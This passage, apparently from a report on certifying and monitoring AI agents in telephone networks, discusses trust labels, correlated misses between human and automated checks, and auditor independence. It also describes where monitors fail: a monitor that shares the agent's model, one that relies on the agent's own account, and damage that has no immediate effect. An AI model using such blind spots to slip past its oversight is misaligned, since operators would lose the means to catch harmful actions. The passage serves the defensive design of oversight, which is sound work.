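The issuer's reputation could explain some of this disagreement, because a seal from an unknown body gives people little reason to change their minds. Tausch and colleagues also suggest a "tipping point" beyond which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system enough. This fits Scharowski and colleagues' results, in which a label raised willingness to use AI from 36 to 64 for hiring but only from 75 to 80 for price comparison. If there is such a tipping point, certificates could have more effect on agents in critical systems, which many customers distrust, than on most other AI products. No experiment cited here tested such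 an agent.

Tausch and colleagues also tested formal verification, the strongest technical guarantee available. It is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Here, the proof guaranteed that the adviser would take people's investment preferences into account, but it had as little effect as the certificate. People's ratings changed much more when they learned whether the investment had made or lost money, even though one result is far weaker evidence than a proof.

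A company has to know what a proof covers. A proof that an agent never changes a core router would be valuable, but it would not show that the agent chooses the right repair on the other routers.

### Words and behaviour

These experiments measured ratings, intentions and imaginary investments, and no participant experienced the failure of a certified system. What people say about their trust may change without much change in what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which tested warnings rather than certificates, people had real conversations about a personal dilemma with an AI designed to agree with them too readily. Explicit warnings about this slightly lowered their trust in the AI, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the type of trust and the wording, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

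A certificate could make an executive more positive about an agent without changing what the company lets it do. Conversely, a purchasing department might refuse any agent that lacks a certificate, even if nobody there finds certificates reassuring.

None of these surveys and experiments included companies deciding whether to buy an agent or how much freedom to give it. Companies can read the audit report behind a certificate, question the auditor and negotiate what the next audit will cover, so results from the general public may not apply to them.

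The closest evidence from businesses is about their problems with monitoring. Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* surveyed 919 leaders responsible for AI agents. Fifty-one percent named the technical difficulty of managing and monitoring agents at scale as a barrier, and 42 percent named limited real-time visibility. Forty-four percent still checked messages between their agents by hand. Dynatrace did not ask whether these companies would remove an approval step if they had an independent monitor.

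### When two checks miss the same actions

Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions a year, and an engineer and a monitoring program each catch 80 percent of them. The engineer alone would miss two. Adding the program reduces that to an average of 0.4 a year if its misses are unrelated to the engineer's, but leaves it at two if the program misses the same actions.

Most pairs of checks will fall between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the chance that both miss a harmful action is 0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8. Out of ten harmful actions, 0.4 + 1.6*r* get through on average.

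| Second check | Correlation with the engineer's misses | Harmful actions that get through each year |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Catches 80% | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Catches 80% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Catches 80% | 1 | 2.0 |
| Catches 60% | 0 | 0.8 |

A monitor that catches 60 percent of harmful actions can therefore be a better second check than one that catches 80 percent, if its misses are unrelated to the engineer's. A company that compares monitors only by accuracy may buy the wrong one.

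A second check is worth paying for only if it catches outages that the first one misses. In the earlier example, an agent caused one $2 million outage a year, and a check that stopped 80 percent of outages cut the expected annual loss to $400,000. A second check that also stopped 80 percent, with misses unrelated to the first check's, would cut the loss to $80,000, so the company could pay up to $320,000 a year for it.

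A monitor built on the same language model as the agent is likely to share some of its mistakes. If the model is wrong about how one manufacturer's routers handle a command, the agent may propose that command and the monitor may approve it. Misleading text in a log file could cause errors in both. Products from different vendors may use the same model, so a customer has to ask which model each one uses.

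A monitor that uses the same model as the agent can still be useful, because it has a different task, it can look at evidence the agent never saw, and recognising a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding one. A monitor that uses a different model may still make the same mistakes as the agent, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public text. A fixed rule, or a direct measurement of how many calls are connecting, has less in common with the agent than any language model does.

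DeBardeleben recommends "engineered heterogeneity", meaning that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. The argument is based on engineering principles, without data on how much this separation helps.

People and programs can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the program and the paid testers together caught 89.6 percent, compared with the roughly 90.5 percent expected if their misses were unrelated. The gap is small mainly because the testers caught so few. Anthropic made both the program and the agent, so the program is not an independent monitor in the sense used here.

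A company can measure how often the engineer and the monitor miss the same harmful commands on its own network. It could send both of them 100 harmful test commands that cannot run. If each misses 20 and their misses are unrelated, about four commands would get past both. If 15 or more get past both, the second check adds little protection.

### Trust that a label has not earned

Certificates can make people less vigilant. In an experiment summarised by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, people planned to be slightly less vigilant with a certified system than with an uncertified one (3.67 compared with 3.87 on average). They also trusted the certified system more before using it (3.53 compared with 3.19). Some of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

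A certificate deserves less trust the more often it goes to unsafe products. Suppose half the agents on the market are safe enough for a telephone network, and an auditor passes 95 percent of the safe ones and 10 percent of the unsafe ones. A certified agent has about a 90 percent chance of being safe. If a more lenient auditor passes 40 percent of the unsafe ones, the chance falls to about 70 percent, though its certificate may look just as impressive to the customer.

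Vendors can make this worse by trying several auditors. If an unsafe agent has a 10 percent chance of passing with each of three strict auditors, and their decisions are independent, it has a 27 percent chance of passing at least one audit. If vendors publish only the audits they pass, only about 79 percent of certified agents are safe. Scharowski and colleagues point out that under a voluntary scheme, customers cannot tell whether a product without a label failed an audit or never had one.

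These arguments support improving certificates as much as abolishing them. A scheme could require vendors to register every audit before it starts and to publish the failures. Scharowski and colleagues suggest putting performance figures in the label or beside it. A certificate can also reduce excessive distrust by leading a company to try a good agent that it would otherwise have rejected out of habit.

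de Almeida and colleagues found a side effect that could go either way. People who had seen a certified system trusted uncertified systems less. This is useful if most uncertified agents really are worse, but it penalises a small vendor with a good agent that cannot afford an audit.

A certificate for the agent alone may also miss risks that arise when people use it. In interviews about certification that OwnYourAI also summarises, experts said auditors should assess the person and the AI as a team when the AI supports decisions, such as those in medicine. An auditor who tests the agent with a fresh, attentive engineer will overstate how safe it is with a tired one who approves nearly everything.

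### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor who depends on a vendor for work has a reason to be lenient, because the vendor can hire a different auditor next year. The public seems to understand this. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49 percent of participants named the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and 5 percent a company. Interviewees also wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the organisations they audit.

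Auditors need evidence that the vendor does not control, as well as financial independence from the vendor. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) warns that AI companies may misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. Companies usually justify the limits by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Some of these reasons are sound. For example, a public report should not explain how to attack an agent on a telephone network. But an auditor who sees only the tests that the vendor selected can do little more than confirm the vendor's account.

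The customer can choose and pay the auditor, and make the auditor's access a condition of the purchase. A large telephone company could probably insist on this, and several smaller ones could share the cost of a single audit. An insurer that covers the agent's failures has its own money at stake, so it has less reason to want a flattering result than an auditor paid by the vendor. A regulator could assign auditors so that vendors can't choose the most lenient one, but the regulator would need people with the skills to judge the auditors' work.

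Companies often have a legitimate reason to keep some checks internal, because their own staff know the system better and can see confidential material. Scharowski and colleagues mention "cooperative audits", in which inside and outside auditors work together, as a possible compromise. The customer would still need to know who wrote the conclusions and whether the vendor could change them.

### Monitoring more capable models

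According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the most capable AI models are becoming harder to oversee. A monitor that works well with this year's agent may therefore miss more with next year's. So an audit of the monitor can go out of date, just as an audit of the agent can.

The problem is likely to be worst for monitors that depend on the agent's own account of its actions. A program that reads the commands arriving at a router, or counts failed calls, does not need that account. It can still miss damage with no immediate effect, such as a deleted routing filter, unless it has a rule about filters or compares the new configuration with the old one.

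Monitors can improve too, since their makers can also use newer models, but a company should not assume that they will improve as fast as agents. Whenever the vendor replaces the agent's model, the company can repeat the test with 100 harmless copies of dangerous commands and include new commands that neither the agent's vendor nor the monitor's has seen. If the monitor catches fewer than before, the company can restore an approval step or tighten the agent's limits until the monitor improves.
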